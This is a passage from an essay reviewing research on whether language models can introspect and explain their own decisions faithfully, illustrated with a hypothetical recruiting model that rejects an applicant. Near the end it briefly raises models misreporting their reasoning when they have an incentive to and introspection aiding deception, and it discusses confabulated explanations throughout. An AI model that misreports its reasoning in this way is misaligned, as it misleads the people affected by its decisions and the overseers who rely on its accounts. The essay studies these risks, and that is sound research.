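Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) doubt that such comparisons reveal privileged access. According to Atkinson and colleagues, Song's group tested models' judgements about language and found that similarity between models largely explained any advantage a model had in reporting on itself. Similar models tend to give similar answers, so each can predict the other's answers from its own. No other model is as similar to Llama as Llama itself, so Llama should predict itself best even if it has no special access to its own workings.

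In a second paper, Song and colleagues discussed models that estimate their own "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. A model might read its own erratic text and correctly infer that its temperature is high. The setting would have caused the estimate, but another model could make the same estimate from the same text. Song and colleagues argue that introspection requires privileged access as well as this causal link. That seems a reasonable definition of introspection, but it is too demanding as a condition for trust. An estimate may be reliable even if the employer could have got it from another model.

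### Planting a concept

Researchers need to know a model's current internal state to check whether the model can report it, so Lindsey created the state.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its activations are the numbers that represent its state at each layer. Lindsey recorded the activations produced by a text in capital letters and subtracted those produced by a comparison text, which gave a pattern for "all caps". Lindsey then told Claude Opus 4.1 that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. In one run, the model said it noticed an injected thought that seemed to be about loudness or shouting.

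Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injected thought about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey injected a concept at the best layer and strength. They almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. Before they had written anything that could have given the concept away, they said they had noticed something, so they weren't just reading their own output. But Lindsey warns that they may have made up other details, such as a remark that the thought seemed "overly intense".

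Naming the concept is not enough to show that a model has recognised its own state. Suppose a pattern for "love" makes a model more likely to write that word. The model might begin a reply with "I am thinking about" and end it with "love" without having noticed anything about itself beforehand. Lindsey therefore asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought, since a push towards the word "love" shouldn't by itself produce a "yes". But *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) cites evidence that interfering with a model's activations can make it more likely to say yes in general, so this precaution may not be enough.

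Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with swapped photographs. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply, where it made no sense, and the model then said it had written the word by accident. But when Lindsey also planted a pattern for "bread" in the model's earlier activations, the model said it had meant to write the word. It was evidently checking its earlier state as well as the text. The second answer was grounded in that state but still misleading, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention to write it.

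Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the injection experiment in openly available models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) explains that they investigated whether a model might detect an injection only because the injection makes the text in front of the model seem unusual. For instance, a calmly worded question might seem out of place to a model with "shouting" added to its activations. They found that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that a model can register that something is wrong without access to what it is. Ferrara cites similar findings, including one by Singh and colleagues that models can't reliably distinguish interference with their internal state from manipulation of their input.

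If so, "something unusual is happening" may be a grounded report even when "I am thinking about shouting" is not. The second kind of report matters much more to the employer. If a model detected something odd about its decision on Katie but couldn't tell whether it involved her name or her experience, its report would at best give the employer a reason to look at the decision again.

Ferrara's own results are more negative. Ferrara altered the activations of eight openly available models, with up to 15 billion parameters each, and asked them whether anything had changed. Ferrara also asked them in runs where nothing had been altered. The models scored 0.5007 on a measure where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1. The models may have been too small, or the alterations may have been harder to notice than Lindsey's.

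The necessary information was there, however. In two of the models, a simple statistical test on the activations could detect whether Ferrara had altered them, with 95.8 and 75 per cent accuracy. Another model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but was much less confident in it after an alteration. This recalls the people whose pupils widened at a swapped photograph even when they didn't report the swap.

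Training can connect this information to what a model says. Ferrara trained a model to report such alterations, and it then correctly classified 100 altered and 100 unaltered runs, even though the alterations were in directions that weren't used in training. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2026) trained models to detect injected concepts with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy and no false alarms. The models named 71.2 per cent of concepts that weren't in their training. But nobody injects concepts into a recruiting model in normal use, and a model that can detect such tampering may still be unable to say why it rejected Katie.

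### One mechanism for choosing and reporting

Atkinson and colleagues studied preferences that a model had learned and acted on. They invented preferences for 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa's preferences about washing machines. They randomly chose the weight each character gave to each of five attributes, such as noise and price, so that the model couldn't guess the weights from common sense. They then trained the model to choose between pairs of items as each character would, using the same kind of weighted sum that Morris's group used for homes. They never told it the weights or trained it to report them.

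The researchers then inferred the weights that best explained the model's choices and asked the model in separate conversations what weights it had used. The model couldn't see its earlier choices, so it couldn't work out the answer from them.

After 1,000 training steps, the weights behind the choices of the largest Qwen3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights but only 0.25 with the weights the model reported. After 3,000 steps, these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The model learned to make good choices before it could accurately report how it made them, and its reports then became accurate without any training in giving them.

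The smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose nearly as well, but their reports of these new preferences never became accurate. In two of them, the correlation was negative, which the researchers can't explain. A large model from another family, Gemma 4, gave accurate reports without the delay.

The accurate reports might still have been ungrounded. The model could have stored the preferences twice, once for choosing and once for describing its choices, with nothing to keep the two copies consistent. Atkinson and colleagues therefore looked at whether the model used the same parts for both.

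For each of 32 new characters, the researchers trained two small add-ons to learn that character's preferences, one for the model as it was after 1,000 steps and one for the model after 3,000 steps. Every resulting model chose well, but only those built on the later version reported their preferences accurately. The researchers then estimated how much each part of the add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no similarity.

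The faithful and unfaithful models also differed in which layer mattered most for choosing. It was layer 38 of 64 in the faithful models and layer 49 in the unfaithful ones. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both. The researchers suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for its existing mechanisms for putting things into words to use it. They found some support for this in a smaller model with 40 layers, which reported its preferences much more accurately when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all of them.

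To check that the shared parts mattered, the researchers switched on only the parts of an add-on that were most important for one task and tested the model on the other task. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the add-on's effect.

This is good evidence that choosing and reporting draw on shared information in the faithful models. It is less clear that the similarity score is a general test of faithfulness. All the faithful models were built on one version of the original model and all the unfaithful ones on another, so other differences between the versions could explain some of the gap in scores. The two groups' scores also overlap too much to tell from a score whether a particular model is faithful. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", one that describes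 itself accurately through an ungrounded process.

The method is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to understand or verify the report. If it worked for complicated decisions, researchers could use it where they have no independent way to find out what a model relied on. So far, they have used it only on simple preferences with five known weights.

### Training models to explain themselves

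Self-reports don't reliably become faithful on their own, but developers could train models to report faithfully. Atkinson and colleagues describe a study by Li and colleagues (2025), which found that models need fewer examples to learn to explain themselves than to explain other models. But models change as they learn, so the examples can go out of date, and a model trained on old examples might only learn to repeat facts about an earlier version of itself.

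In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this with the Qwen3-8B model. They gave it multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and recorded whether the hint changed its answer. They then trained it to say how its answer would change without the hint. The training also penalised it for departing from its original answers, but some changed anyway.

Some of the training examples no longer matched the model's behaviour. In those cases, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 82 per cent for a model trained to explain its judgements of people's conduct in online stories, and 63 per cent for one trained to explain why it refused requests. A model that had only memorised its examples would have described its old behaviour, so these results are evidence that the explanations were grounded in current behaviour.

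The researchers also copied activations from one question to another. When this changed the model's answer, its explanation tended to change in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. This suggests that the model's answers and explanations relied on the same internal information.

The explanations also extended to behaviour the model learned later. Guo and colleagues taught it to answer nonsense questions about an imaginary world, without giving it any explanations of those answers. It correctly predicted how removing a hint would affect its answer for 90.5 per cent of these questions, and for 79.8 per cent of nonsense questions it had never seen. Before explanation training, the model scored only 14 to 18 per cent on the three main tasks, even when given a few examples.

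The coupling between explanation and behaviour has limits. Without the penalty for changing answers, the model's behaviour changed more, and its explanations fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. In another test, the coupling appeared only if at least 70 per cent of the training explanations correctly described the model at the time. The method also needs behaviour that varies, because a model that refuses almost every harmful request, whoever makes it, can score well by always saying that the user's role makes no difference.

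A more serious limitation for the employer is that the question specifies which influence to consider. A recruiting model trained in this way could report whether it would have invited Katie if her CV had carried a man's name. That would be easier than submitting the CV twice, but the employer would still have to think of asking about names. Guo and colleagues also trained and tested each model on a single kind of influence, so a model that accurately reports the effect of hints might be very poor at reporting the effect of names.

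A model that gives faithful and grounded reports in tests may still give dishonest ones elsewhere. Lindsey notes that better introspection might help a model deceive people. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that a model might misreport its reasoning when it has an incentive to, and they consider self-reports relatively weak evidence. They recommend testing a self-report by changing whatever the model says it relied on and seeing whether its answer changes. They also say that a self-report can't establish that something is absent, but an employer who asks about Katie is likely to want assurance that her name played no part.

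### Does giving a reason commit a model to anything?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* argues that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. On this view, if we accept Roger's explanations even though he sometimes confabulates, we shouldn't reject a machine's explanations just because it sometimes confabulates too.

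Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that the comparison overlooks what people do after giving a reason. On the mindshaping view, a recruiter who cites lack of experience commits himself to treating experience as important, so even a false explanation can become a better guide to his later decisions.

Peters contrasts this with systems in which one program makes a decision and a second, simpler program explains it. Suppose a program that predicts reoffending relies on ethnicity, but the explaining program cites age because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation does not make the first program start using age, so the mistake will remain until a programmer corrects it. Peters adds that letting the second program constrain the first would often defeat the purpose of using a complex program, which is its greater accuracy.

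Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of machines, and this seems right. But the argument that people usually act in line with the reasons they give is weaker. Peters infers this partly from how rarely people accuse one another of inconsistency. Such accusations may be rare because nobody checks, as when Roger sorts applications alone. A recruiter can also start using the reason he gave while the original influence still affects him, so he may favour both experience and men.

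Language models don't fit Peters's description of machines exactly, because the same model makes the decision and explains it. The explanation also becomes part of the text from which the model calculates its next answer. If the model says it rejected Katie for lack of experience and then assesses another CV in the same conversation, that statement may lead it to give experience more weight. But this is a poor substitute for a commitment, because a statement by the user could have the same effect, and models sometimes abandon an answer just because someone asks whether they are sure. If the employer starts a new conversation for each applicant, the explanation will have no effect on the next decision.

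The training experiments give better evidence that a model's explanations and behaviour can stay consistent. However, in these experiments the explanations follow the behaviour, whereas Peters has in mind behaviour that follows explanations. This resembles the "downward" self-regulation that de Bruin and Strijbos describe in people. Atkinson's group trained a model only to choose, and its reports came to match its choices. The models in Guo and colleagues' main experiments also described their changed behaviour.

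One of Guo and colleagues' results counts against the idea that teaching a model to describe itself in a certain way will make the description true. They trained one model without a penalty for changing its answers, so its behaviour was free to shift to match its explanations. Its behaviour changed a good deal, but its explanations ended up fitting the new behaviour less well than the old.

So Peters's claim that explanations can't affect decisions is too strong for language models, though none of these experiments showed a model holding itself to a reason it had given. The difference matters because people plan around the reasons they are given. If Katie hears that she was rejected for lack of experience, she may spend a year getting some before she applies again. Peters warns that people may trust a machine's reasons because they assume, as they would with a person, that it will stick to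 them. A faithful and grounded explanation would tell Katie what counted against her this time, but it wouldn't commit the model to judging her by the same standard next year.

### Who owes the explanation?

Keeling thinks people have an obligation to know their reasons. This obligation applies to rational agents, who have attitudes and can hold them for reasons. If a language model has no attitudes, it can't fail to know its reasons for them, so a false explanation is a defect in its output rather than a lapse of rationality.

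If a model does have something like beliefs and preferences, though, agentialists would ask whether it can answer for them. A model can defend its decision, and withdraw it when someone points out a mistake. But unless the developer retrains it or gives it a record of the conversation, it will assess the next applicant as if nobody had objected. Mara, by contrast, can read the budgets before the next vote once she knows that the running order swayed her, and her colleagues can reasonably complain if she doesn't.

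The model might keep to its stated reasons more consistently if it had a record of its past explanations and compared each new decision with them. There would then be more point in holding it to those reasons. But a model could be consistent and still not know why it made its original decision, just as Roger could apply his rule about career gaps to everyone without knowing that Katie's name had influenced him.

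It also matters whether the model can meet the obligation. Burge holds that rational agents can do what they are obliged to do. On that view, a model that can't identify its reasons has no obligation to know them, though training might give it that ability and, with it, the obligation. A developer could then keep its model free of the obligation by never training it to explain itself, which would be a strange reason to expect less of the model. We could avoid this by treating the obligation as a standard that applies even to someone who can't meet it, just as a bankrupt person can owe money they can't pay. But we would still need to know whether a model is the sort of thing that can have an obligation to explain itself.

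In a simpler sense, a model's explanations ought to be faithful and grounded, just as a smoke alarm ought to go off when there is smoke. Hirstein applies this sense of "should" to a working brain. If the alarm stays silent, the manufacturer or the landlord may have failed to meet an obligation, but the alarm has not. The same is true of a recruiting model. Its developer can test whether its explanations track its decisions, and the employer can withhold them from applicants until someone has tested them. If the employer tells Katie that her CV was weaker, it is making that claim itself and owes her a better basis for it than the model's explanation.
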